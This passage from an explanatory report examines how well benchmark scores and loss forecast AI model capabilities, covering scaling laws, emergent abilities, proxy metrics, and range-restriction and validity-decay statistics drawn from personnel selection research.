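The 17 tasks were also ones on which a small model already scored at least ten points above guessing, so the result provides little evidence about abilities that small models lack. Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82% of its true value, depending on the training text. Averaging across tasks lets overestimates cancel underestimates, but this does not help a government worried about one dangerous ability.

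Bhagia and colleagues did better on single tasks, probably in part because they measured loss on each test's own answers. Their predictions were within about 2 points on four of the eight tests, and their average error was 3.8 points for the smaller OLMo model and 4.2 for the larger. The largest errors, 10 and 11 points, were on ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions. When they predicted accuracy from model size and training data in a single step, the average error exceeded 30 points. Some of these fits failed completely, and on one test the formula gave the same accuracy for every model size.

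They also looked for a way to tell in advance which forecasts would fail. As a small model trains, its loss on some tests fluctuates from one saved copy to the next. Across ten tests, the size of these fluctuations correlated at .82 with the error in the second step for the smaller OLMo model. But most of this correlation comes from Winogrande, a test they had excluded from the main forecasts because it was noisy. Without Winogrande, the correlation calculated from their published figures is only about .33, so the fluctuations may identify a very noisy test but can't reliably rank the others.

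Bhagia and colleagues also made the task easier by the way they asked the questions. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, without showing it the list of options, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. Small models do better than chance under this procedure, but score close to chance when they have to pick A, B, C or D from a list. To forecast accuracy in that more usual format, Bhagia and colleagues needed results from the large models' own training, covering the first half of the training run for one model and the first quarter for the other. By then the developer has already spent much of the money that the forecast was supposed to help save.

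Leading developers make such forecasts themselves. OpenAI described predictable scaling as a large focus of its work on GPT-4, and wanted to predict capabilities as well as loss because this could improve safety decisions. For Llama 3, Meta forecast accuracy on ARC-Challenge by first predicting the loss on correct answers from compute, then predicting accuracy from that loss. Developers have better data than anyone else, but they also choose which forecasts to publish, so one good forecast for one test is weak evidence about their forecasts in general.

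### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

On a multiple-choice test, accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of .4 will choose it if the three wrong answers get .2 each, but not if one of them gets .5 and the others get .05 each. A forecaster who predicted the .4 perfectly still wouldn't know whether the model would get the question right.

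In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much predictability is lost when answer probabilities are converted into accuracy. For each question in twelve benchmarks, they calculated how strongly models' scores correlated with training compute within five model families. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above .75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, the share of questions above .75 fell to about 40%. It fell further when they counted only whether the model chose correctly.

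These effects don't average out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is almost as probable as the correct answer, so the average probability of wrong answers isn't enough to predict accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting each wrong option separately, but they don't know whether such predictions would hold for larger models.

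Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version of this idea, replacing the task loss with a measure that includes the wrong options. The second step became more accurate on average, but the complete forecast became worse. On MMLU, the error for the smaller OLMo model rose from 0.6 to 9 points. The new measure varies so little between weak and strong models that a tiny error in the first step becomes a large one in the second. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy.

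Scores on many tasks don't follow a smooth curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores either got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

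The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for a forecaster with better data. Sudden jumps count as failures, although some follow an S-shaped curve that a forecaster could fit with models on both sides of the rise. The models were also small, and small models score near chance on many tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores showed no trend in one group of models with similar losses but did in another group with a wider range of losses. On CommonsenseQA, performance improved smoothly in one set of experiments but not in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. A developer therefore can't assume that a curve from someone else's experiments will work for its own models.

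The choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion about which models perform better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss on ordinary web text, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on program code. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, so its models predict code well without being better at conversation.

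The mix of training text also changes the relation between compute and scores. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard. In the same paper, existing open models with equal loss also had different scores.

Loss predicts capability much better when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with equal loss had equal capability despite differences in size, architecture and method of splitting text into tokens, as long as the training data was fixed. A developer who trains small and large models on the same mix can therefore trust predictions from loss more than an outsider who compares models from different companies. But developers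 often change the mix between generations to try to improve their scores.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. The paper argues that forecasters can't predict such abilities by extending the trend in small models' scores. For example, on a set of two- and three-digit arithmetic problems, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, then rose sharply.

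Extending the flat trend in early scores on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, would have wrongly predicted no progress. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Chinchilla, a later model trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, also did no better than guessing. Google's PaLM then did better than guessing with about five times as much compute and without the changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

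Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. All-or-nothing scoring can hide steady progress, as in the earlier example of work that must meet ten requirements. The next table shows the effect for a task in which a model must get all ten steps right. It assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate per step halves whenever compute grows tenfold.

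| Compute | Success per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10× | 80% | 11% |
| 100× | 90% | 35% |
| 1,000× | 95% | 60% |
| 10,000× | 97.5% | 78% |

On a test with 200 such tasks, the weakest model would complete about one. A researcher who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no successes and then a steep rise, but the success rate per step would improve steadily and could be used to forecast that rise from the weaker models.

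If L is a model's loss per token on the correct answer, its chance of producing all ℓ tokens correctly is about e^(−ℓL). For a ten-token answer, that is about 11% at a loss of 0.22 and 61% at 0.05. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found gradual progress in addition problems, where larger models got more of the digits right.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because all-or-nothing scoring can't explain jumps on tests where the model only chooses between options and has no intermediate steps to get wrong. They also checked six tasks where scores had jumped suddenly, and found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models that scored no better than guessing. That supports the idea of hidden progress, but they couldn't predict from the loss how large a model would have to be before its score rose.

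The later work on wrong options helps explain the jumps on multiple-choice tests. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can rise steadily without changing the model's choice, until it exceeds the probability of the most likely wrong answer. This explanation doesn't make the jumps easy to forecast.

Some abilities may also have a real threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve unless it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages in which it processes text. Changing the metric would not remove that limit. Because the task is artificial, the result shows that thresholds are possible but not that they are common among the abilities people care about. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother scoring removes only some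 jumps.

The two sides disagree less about forecasting than one might expect from the word "mirage". If a smoother measure exists and the forecaster knows how it relates to success, many jumps become predictable. The jump in the final outcome still matters, because an attacker who completes nine of ten steps usually hasn't broken into the system. In real tasks, unlike in the ten-step example, an agent may correct a mistake, or one early mistake may ruin everything after it, so even a perfect forecast of success per step could give a poor forecast of success on the task.

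### Learned predictors and proxy metrics

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to make the forecasts instead of looking for the right formula. They trained it on data from 144 training runs of other language models, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. To forecast a new run, NeuNeu uses the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the new model assigns to individual tokens in a sample of text. These probabilities include details that are lost in the average loss, since two models can have the same average while one is better at predicting common words and the other at predicting rare ones.

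NeuNeu's average error over the rest of the run was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task, even though those curves were given the true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. NeuNeu also gave an 80% range for each forecast, and these ranges contained the actual score 77.6% of the time.

But NeuNeu, unlike the S-shaped curves, used the new model's own early scores. Hu and colleagues also tested a version of the network that used only those scores. Its average error on ten standard tests was about 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curves and 1.8 for the full network, so most of the improvement didn't depend on token probabilities. The forecasts also extended only to the end of a run already under way, at most five times further in compute, and the models had no more than 12 billion parameters. Such forecasts could help a developer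 decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but this is much more limited than forecasting next year's frontier model.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a better quantity to extrapolate than loss. They had a model read an expert's written solution and measured how well it predicted each next token. One such measure is how often the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict an expert's solution fairly well, so these proxy metrics can show progress while the model's score is still zero.

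They tested the idea on saved copies of OLMo 3 7B, fitting curves to the early part of training to predict the model's scores at the end, after about 18 times as much training compute. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. But proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the proxy forecast was 6.9 points off, while the forecast from compute was almost exact. Some of these differences are probably luck, because the test used only one model and one final score per benchmark.

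The ten benchmarks were also fairly easy multiple-choice tests. Patel and colleagues showed that proxy metrics on harder reasoning problems changed smoothly during training, but they did not forecast the final scores on those problems or test the method on agents. These gaps matter because forecasters today most need early signals on hard problems and long tasks, before scores start to rise.

### What training compute leaves out

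Most of this research concerns models straight after pre-training, and Gadre and colleagues note that they did not study post-training. This omission matters more now that developers rely on reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains two identical models on the same text, then trains one of them at length with reinforcement learning on programming. A formula based on pre-training compute predicts the same score for both, although the model given reinforcement learning will probably be much better at programming.

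Adding reinforcement learning compute to the total doesn't solve the problem, because an operation spent on programming exercises may raise programming scores far more than one spent on predicting web text, and do little for other scores. Forecasters can't simply replace compute with the loss on ordinary text either, because reinforcement learning rewards successful answers and doesn't necessarily make the model better at predicting text. They would need a separate curve for each kind of training, and enough models to fit each one.

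Longer reasoning at the time of use can raise a model's score without any further training, as written reasoning did on school mathematics problems in Ruan and colleagues' study. A curve fitted to training compute therefore predicts a new model's score only if that model is allowed to reason for about as long as the models used to fit the curve.

Outsiders face all of these problems and often don't know how much compute was used to train the best models. Researchers can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of training, but those figures are often uncertain too. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.8 to the log-odds of success on some test. If an outsider's estimate of a new model's compute is three times the true figure, the forecast will be 70% for a model that should score 50%. Poor compute estimates may be one reason Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were less accurate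 when they started from compute instead of release date.

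## Checking whether the sample of models is too narrow

Fitting any of these relations requires models with scores on both the predictor and the outcome, and those models are seldom a representative sample of the ones the forecast is about. Long agent tests are expensive, so evaluators often run them only on a few leading models. Question sets that are cheap to run have scores for hundreds of models, many of them old and weak. The same benchmark can appear to predict the outcome poorly among leading models but very well in a mixed group.

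Employers have a similar problem because they see how well applicants do the job only if they hire them. If a firm hires only high scorers on a test, its staff differ little in score, so most of the differences in their work come from effort, health and luck. The correlation between score and performance is then lower among the staff than it would be among all applicants, an effect called range restriction. The opposite effect, range enhancement, occurs when a sample is more varied than the population of interest, which makes the correlation too high.

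### Thorndike's formula

The standard correction for range restriction goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1903. Psychologists know it as Case II, from a 1949 textbook by Robert Thorndike:

R = r(S/s) / √(1 − r² + r²(S/s)²)

Here r is the correlation in the narrow sample and R is the correlation in the wider population. The predictor's standard deviation is s in the sample and S in the population. A forecaster may also want to go the other way, from a published correlation across many models to what it implies for a few similar ones. With u = s/S, the inverse is:

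r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

Suppose a benchmark's scores correlate .80 with success at office work across all existing models, and the leading models' scores are only 40% as spread out. Then uR is .4 × .8 = .32, the square root is .68, and the correlation among the leading models is .32/.68 = .47. The table shows the results for other values.

| Spread in the narrow group | If R = .50 | If R = .80 | If R = .95 |
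|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | .42 | .73 | .92 |
| 60% | .33 | .62 | .88 |
| 40% | .23 | .47 | .77 |
| 20% | .11 | .26 | .52 |

The benchmark in the example is still as good a measure as before. Suppose that, across all models, the standard deviation is 20 points for benchmark scores and 15 points for success rates. The slope of the best-fitting line is .8 × 15/20 = 0.6, so a model that scores ten points higher on the benchmark should have a success rate about six points higher. Success rates scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − .8²) = 9 points.

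Among the leading models, the benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. The slope is still 0.6 and the typical error is still 9 points, so the success rates have a standard deviation of √((0.6 × 8)² + 9²) = 10.2 points, and the correlation is 4.8/10.2 = .47.

Compared with guessing the group's average, using the benchmark reduces the typical error from 15 points to 9 across all models, but only from 10.2 to 9 among the leading models. The line is still useful for estimating a leading model's success rate, but it is little help in telling which of two leading models is better.

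### How models get into the sample

The example assumes that somebody picked the leading models by their scores on the benchmark itself. Psychologists call this direct restriction. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) points out that direct restriction lowers correlations but leaves regression coefficients, such as the slope, unchanged.

More often, selection is based on something other than the test score, as when a firm hires people based on interviews and later tries out a reasoning test on its staff. This is called indirect restriction, and it narrows the range of reasoning scores only to the extent that they are related to the interview results. An evaluator who picks models by release date, price or leaderboard rank indirectly restricts the range of the models' benchmark scores.

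Indirect restriction can make a new test look better than an old one. *The Development of the ATC Selection Battery* describes this problem in the hiring of air traffic controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hired controllers using five tests, and also gave 7,000 applicants some new tests. It had measures of job success only for the people it hired. Selection had narrowed the range of scores on the old tests more than on the new ones, so the new tests would show higher correlations with job success even if they were no better at predicting it.

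Selecting people by their scores on one test can lower that test's correlation with later success much more than it lowers another test's. Suppose an old test and a new one each have a correlation of .5 with job success among applicants, and also with each other. If hiring on the old test cuts the standard deviation of its scores to 40% of what it was among applicants, its correlation with success falls to .23 among those hired, while the new test's falls only to .37. Similarly, if evaluators used a famous benchmark to decide which models to put through an expensive agent test, that benchmark could seem to predict agent performance worse than an obscure one that was equally good.

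Selecting models by their outcomes is worse for a forecaster because it also changes the slope. Suppose developers publish agent results only for models that did well, so that the published success rates have only 40% of the full set's spread. In the earlier example, the correlation again falls to .47, but the slope falls too, from 0.6 to about 0.2. A forecaster who used that slope would predict far too little progress.

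### An experiment with unselected pilots

In an illustration in the FAA report, a correlation of .88 among all applicants falls to .15 among those selected. This case is extreme, because by Thorndike's formula, selection on the test alone would cause such a fall only if it left about 8% of the original spread in test scores.

The US Army Air Forces collected data on the problem during the Second World War. They normally chose trainee pilots with a qualifying exam, followed by about 20 tests that they combined into a score from 1 to 9, called the pilot stanine. In 1943 their psychologists arranged for a group of men to enter pilot training however badly they did on the tests. *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) includes a chapter by Thorndike on what happened.

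About ten recruiting boards offered applicants the chance to skip a college course and start flying sooner. The boards accepted volunteers who passed the medical examination, even if they failed the qualifying exam, as about 42% did. The men's service records did not show their stanine scores, so the flying schools could not treat them differently because of those scores.

About 20% of the 1,311 men finished training. None of the 150 men with a stanine of 1 graduated, and 16 of the 291 with a 2 or 3 did. Of the 98 men with an 8 or 9, 15 dropped out because of poor flying, fear or their own request. The correlation between stanine and graduation was about .64, which is very high for a selection test.

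The psychologists also looked at the 136 men who would have met the much stricter standards in force at the end of the war. Among them, the correlation was only .18. The correlation for a test of mechanical principles fell from .44 to .03. Someone with data on only those 136 men might well have abandoned a selection system that worked.

Thorndike's formula accounts for most of the fall. The scores of men with stanines of 7, 8 or 9 have about a third of the spread of the whole group's scores, which would lower a correlation of .64 to about .27. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance in a sample of 136.

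A less severe selection shows the effect of indirect restriction. When DuBois and colleagues counted only the men who had passed the qualifying exam, the correlation between graduation and the Army's general intelligence test, which was closely related to the exam, fell from .31 to .17. The correlation between graduation and a rudder-control test, which had a correlation of only .22 with the exam, stayed at .40.

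AI evaluators can run this kind of experiment much more cheaply, because many old, weak models are still available. If an agent test has results only for leading models, running it on a dozen weaker ones would show whether a low correlation comes from the narrow sample or from a bad predictor.

### The dispute over correcting hiring studies

In most hiring studies, the spread of applicants' scores is unknown, so researchers have to estimate S. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of the field put the validity of general mental ability tests at .51 after corrections. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) restates a 2022 analysis that lowered the figure to .31.

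Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object to the numbers that earlier researchers put into it. Estimates of range restriction generally come from predictive studies, because only those have applicants' scores to compare with the scores of the people hired. Restriction can be severe in these studies, especially if the firm uses the test to choose its staff. Earlier researchers applied the average from predictive studies to all studies, most of which were concurrent. In a concurrent study, the firm has seldom used the test being examined to hire its staff, so restriction is indirect, and Sackett and colleagues argue that it is usually small.

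Thorndike's formula shows roughly how much this matters. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, report that Hunter's original correction assumed that workers' scores spread 67% as widely as applicants'. The formula then raises a correlation of .31 to .44, but it would raise it only to .34 if workers' scores spread 90% as widely.

The revision also changed the ranking of hiring methods.

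| Method | Validity in 1998 | Revised validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 |
| Life-history questionnaires with scoring based on data | .35 | .38 |
| Work sample tests | .54 | .33 |
| General mental ability tests | .51 | .31 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 |

The top-ranked methods are specific to the job, which supports the earlier advice to start with the benchmark most like the outcome. But averages are only a rough guide to a particular case. For example, the validity of structured interviews varied between settings, with an 80% range of .18 to .66.

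A wrong correction can also lead someone to keep or drop the wrong predictor. Sackett and colleagues calculated the combined validity of six common methods with and without the ability test. Leaving the test out lowered the combined validity from .66 to .46 on the old figures, but only from .61 to .56 on the new ones.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, reply that restriction in concurrent studies can be substantial. How much a test's scores narrow depends on how strict the hiring was and on how closely the test is related to the real basis for hiring:

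u = √(1 − c²(1 − v²))

Here c is the correlation among applicants between the test and the measure used for hiring, and v is the spread of that measure among those hired, as a fraction of its spread among all applicants. If a firm hires the top tenth of its applicants, v is about .41. The spread of test scores among its staff is then 89% of the spread among applicants if c is .5, 77% if c is .7, and 57% if c is .9.

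Sackett and colleagues say that the correlation between different types of hiring method is almost always below .5. They agree that it can be higher, for instance when a firm replaces one reasoning test with another, but find it implausible that the average study has both a very high correlation and very strict hiring. But Oh, Le and Roth consider high correlations plausible and say that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also argue that Sackett and colleagues' method underestimates the effects of restriction.

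Oh, Mendoza and Le add that, on average, workers' scores on cognitive tests spread only about 70% as widely as applicants', compared with over 90% for personality tests. A rule against correcting any concurrent study therefore seems too sweeping to them. But these figures require data on applicants, so they may come mostly from the studies Sackett and colleagues consider unrepresentative.

A better objection is that predictive and concurrent studies have similar uncorrected results. Cucina and Hayes cite averages of .23 and .21, respectively, for general ability. If range restriction were much greater in predictive studies, their average should be clearly lower. This isn't decisive, because the two kinds of study also differ in other ways. For example, predictive studies test applicants, who have more reason to try hard than the employees tested in concurrent studies.

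Cucina and Hayes also question the use of supervisors' ratings as the outcome. In data that Hunter collected, general ability had an average correlation of .49 with hands-on tests of job performance and .27 with supervisors' ratings, neither corrected for range restriction. The choice of outcome changed the correlation by about as much as the two sides' disagreement over range restriction does. Sackett and colleagues think hands-on tests measure maximum performance, which should depend more on ability than everyday work does. Cucina and Hayes doubt that people in these studies always do their best, since they often know the results are only for research.

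When the spread of applicants' scores is unknown, Sackett and colleagues recommend reporting the uncorrected correlation and saying it is probably too low, whereas Oh, Mendoza and Le would estimate the spread from national data on applicants, reduced by about 10% because the applicants for any one job are more alike. They are right that leaving the correlation uncorrected assumes the sample's scores vary as much as the applicants' do, which is also a guess. Readers can judge either choice only if the researchers publish the uncorrected correlation and the spread they assumed.

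AI forecasters often have better information because public leaderboards show how widely existing models' scores spread. They can then use Thorndike's formula to help compare studies. Suppose one benchmark has a correlation of .75 with an outcome across all current models, and another has a correlation of .60 with the same outcome among models whose scores spread half as widely. If those models were selected directly on their benchmark scores, the .60 corresponds to .83 across all current models, so the second benchmark is probably the better predictor.

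### Comparing only the leading models

Leading models' scores are close together compared with the range of scores over the last few years. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a sample from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2 covers 44 points (130 to 174), while one from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 covers only eight (166 to 174). If the models are evenly spaced in both samples, the narrow sample has 18% of the wide one's spread, and a correlation of .95 between the index and some outcome in the wide sample would fall to .48 in the narrow one. With only six models in the narrow sample, a measured correlation of .48 would have a 95% interval from about −.54 to .93, so the forecaster would learn almost nothing from it.

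Perlitz and colleagues compared more than 40 benchmarks in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024) and found that benchmarks agreed less when the models were close in rank. A published figure for the agreement between two benchmarks therefore means little without a description of the models compared.

*Benchmark^2* (2026) measured agreement between mathematics benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which compares how two benchmarks order each pair of models. τ was about .62 to .71 between AIME 2024, a set of school competition problems, and the other benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means AIME 2024 and each of the others put 81% to 86% of pairs in the same order. The paper also scored how well each benchmark separates models. AIME 2024's score had a wide 95% interval, from 0.54 to 1.19, partly because the score depended on which models were in the sample.

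The benchmark can also make scores close together. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges of other models' answers. Their scores spanned 13.5 points on MT-Bench, which compares their judgments with people's preferences, and 60.4 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether they recognise correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 came sixteenth and fifth.

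The narrow range of scores on MT-Bench is only part of the explanation, since a model may be good at predicting people's preferences and bad at spotting errors. But when the scores of 21 models fall within a 13.5-point range, a difference of one or two points can move a model several places in the ranking. A forecaster who needs a ranking should therefore check how far apart the scores are.

### Pooling old and new models

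Adding older models to the sample makes correlations higher and more stable, but the higher correlation may be a poor guide to the models of interest. Suppose 20 old models average 30% on both a coding benchmark and a test of office work, and 20 new models average 70% on both. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all 40 models, the correlation is still .80.

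New models that score 60% on coding and new models that score 80% should both average 70% on office work. But the best-fitting line through all 40 models has a slope of 0.8, so it predicts 58% for the first group and 74% for the second. Someone who used coding scores to choose between new models would expect a 16-point difference in office work when there should be none on average.

Thorndike's formula would not reveal the mistake, because it assumes the same slope in the narrow group and the wide one. Here the slope is 0.8 across generations and zero within each. Plotting the generations in different colours would reveal the mistake, as would fitting a separate line to each generation or computing correlations that control for release date.

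*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports scores that fall into two separate groups. With the most extreme of its 47 human evaluators left out, Claude scored 46.6% and Gemini 49.0%, while eight other models scored near the maximum. Every pair among those eight was equivalent to within five points. A correlation between this test and another across both groups would depend almost entirely on the gap between the groups.

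The wide sample is still appropriate for some questions. A firm that wants to know whether replacing a three-year-old model will improve its office work needs to predict the difference between generations. A forecaster who uses that difference to predict how next year's models will perform must assume that whatever raised both scores in the past will keep raising them together.

### Scores near the maximum

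A saturated benchmark narrows the spread of scores much as range restriction does, but nobody has selected the models, and their abilities may still differ greatly. If ten models all score between 94% and 96%, much of the difference between their scores may come from luck and faulty questions. Thorndike's formula cannot recover differences in ability that the scores no longer reflect.

When the outcome is close to its maximum, the predictor may still separate the models well, but the line relating it to the outcome flattens. An increase of one unit in log-odds raises a success rate from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. A slope fitted to models with middling success rates will therefore overestimate improvement among the best models, and may even predict success rates above 100%.

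Errors also get smaller near the maximum score, which can make a forecast look better than it is. If every leading model succeeds on 95% to 99% of tasks, a forecaster who always says 97% will never be off by more than two points. A fair test compares the method's error with that of a constant guess.

### Why the formula cannot rescue an extrapolation

Thorndike's formula for correcting for a narrow sample requires the spread of scores in the whole population. A hiring firm can calculate this spread if it has the test scores of the applicants it turned down. Nobody knows the spread for a population that includes models from 2028, so the formula can't be used to correct for the absence of future models.

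The formula also assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the errors are equally large everywhere, as the FAA report states when it derives its formulas. These assumptions are reasonable for many hiring tests over the range of ordinary applicants, but a benchmark score can't keep following a sloping line because it must lie between 0 and 100%.

In the simplified example of an observational scaling law, the success rate was 1.8% at a capability of S = 0, 5.7% at S = 1 and 69% at S = 4. A straight line through the first two points gives only 17% at S = 4. The curve is nearly straight between S = 0 and S = 1, so a high correlation among models in that range would not show that the line fails at higher capabilities.

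The size of the errors also changes with the success rate. On a test with 200 independent tasks, chance alone produces a standard error of about 3.5 points at a success rate of 50%, compared with one point at 2%. An interval based on weak models' errors would therefore be too narrow for a model in the middle of the scale.

Even if all the assumptions held, the formula would produce only a correlation, so a forecaster who corrects a correlation from .47 to .80 would still have no estimate of next year's score.

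### Checks before making a forecast

The forecaster should first write down which models the forecast is about, such as "the best publicly available agent in June 2027" or "the models a small firm could afford next spring". The forecaster can then see which existing models resemble them and how those existing models got into the sample.

The next step is to report the number of models and the standard deviation of their predictor scores, both for the whole sample and for the group most like the target. The typical error in points belongs beside every correlation. Suppose a forecaster has 60 models, including 15 leading ones, and the numbers match the first example in this section:

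| | All 60 models | Top 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of benchmark scores | 20 points | 8 points |
| Correlation with the outcome | .80 | .47 |
| Slope | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Typical error | 9 points | 9 points |

The lower correlation in the top group is not a concern here, because the slope and the error are the same. If the top group's slope were 0.2 instead, the cause might be that the outcome is near its maximum, that the relation differs between generations, or that selection on the outcome has flattened the line.

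Refitting the line to the top group alone is therefore a useful but weak check. With 15 unrelated models, the 95% interval for a slope of 0.6 would run from about −0.05 to 1.25, compared with about 0.48 to 0.72 for all 60 models, so the forecaster could detect only a very large change in slope.

A more sensitive check is to fit the line on the other 45 models and see whether the top 15 models' actual results are above or below its predictions on average. Individual errors of 9 points largely cancel out over 15 models, so in this example an average miss of about 8 points would stand out even after allowing for uncertainty in the line. If the line misses by that much, the forecaster should try a curve, or convert the scores to log-odds, before forecasting next year's models.

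## Judging how long a fitted relation will last

A relation can pass all of these checks on today's models and still fail on next year's. The equivalent problem in hiring is validity decay. Test scores might correlate at .4 with new employees' job performance in their first month, but at only .3 two years later.

### How much validity decays in people

*Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) covers 41 articles in which researchers tested people once and then measured their performance at least three times. The articles contained 77 sequences of correlations, 54 between a separate test and later performance, and 23 between people's first scores on a task or ability test and their later scores on the same measure. The prediction studies lasted from eight minutes to nearly 22 years.

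For each sequence, they fitted a straight line to the correlations in chronological order and compared the line's two ends. Validity fell in 44 of the 54 prediction sequences and in all 23 of the others. The average fall in the prediction sequences was .15.

Hulin and colleagues tested critics' argument that such falls were statistical artefacts, since scores can bunch together once nearly everyone has mastered a task. They corrected for changes in the spread and reliability of performance scores in the 32 prediction sequences that had the necessary data, and the fall became larger in 27 of them.

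The average fall after both corrections was .60, a figure that later writers often quote. It rests on only 14 sequences, and in one of them the corrected fall was 1.21. A fall that large would require a test to predict performance well at first and the opposite later, for example by going from .70 to −.51, so the correction probably went wrong. The median corrected fall was .29.

Hulin and colleagues preferred a third figure, .45, which is the average without the two most extreme values, 1.21 and .10. But if 14 falls average .60, removing those two leaves an average of .59. So either the .45 comes from a different set of sequences, or one of the averages is wrong.

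The reliability correction is also doubtful. In about 90% of cases, the original researchers had not reported how reliable their performance measures were, so Hulin and colleagues used the correlation between successive measurements instead. That correlation is also low when people's performance really changes, so the correction treats some real change as error and exaggerates the fall. The uncorrected .15 is probably a safer figure.

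Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, objected that few of the studies used a test to predict performance in a real job. Many took place in laboratories, where people practised skills such as following a moving target by hand. Barrett and colleagues also thought that correlations between repeated measurements were weak evidence about selection tests. That objection would rule out the 23 sequences with the most consistent falls. They also pointed out that strict criteria had excluded a large body of data from actual hiring.

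These objections are good reasons not to apply an average fall of .15 to jobs, but they don't explain why 44 of 54 sequences fell. That would be very unlikely if rises and falls were equally common, even allowing for some sequences coming from the same study.

One exception came from more than 20 law schools, where admission test scores predicted students' grades less well over the three years, but college grades predicted third-year grades at least as well as first-year grades. Two predictors of the same outcome can therefore lose accuracy at very different rates, so a forecaster shouldn't assume a single rate for all benchmarks.

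### The simplex pattern

Correlations between repeated ability tests often form a pattern called a simplex. *The Estimation of Incremental Validity in an Employment Setting* (Peterson, Hanson and Wolfe, 1996), a review for the US Navy, describes this pattern. It arises when people's scores change a little between measurements and the changes are unrelated to their earlier scores. The correlation between two distant measurements is then the product of the correlations between the neighbouring measurements that link them.

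Suppose a test has a validity of .50 for performance in the first period, and performance in each period correlates .9 with performance in the next. The validity k periods later is .50 × .9ᵏ, which is .45 after one period and about .30 after five. By then, small changes from one period to the next have removed about two fifths of the test's validity.

If validity kept falling this way, it would approach zero, which seems too pessimistic for people. *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, 2024) found that the correlation between first and second scores on ability tests falls as the time between tests grows, but levels off at about five years. In adults, the correlation stays at .80 or higher for more than five years.

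Validity would level off if the test measured both something permanent and something that fades. Suppose .30 of the initial .50 comes from a permanent ability, and the other .20 shrinks by a tenth each period.

| Periods later | Everything fades | Part is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .50 | .50 |
| 1 | .45 | .48 |
| 5 | .30 | .42 |
| 10 | .17 | .37 |
| 20 | .06 | .32 |

After one period, the two validities differ by only .03, which most studies couldn't detect. After 20 periods, one is five times the other. AI forecasters usually have data on only a few generations of models, so they may be able to see that a relation is weakening but not whether it will level off.

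### Whether people change or the task does

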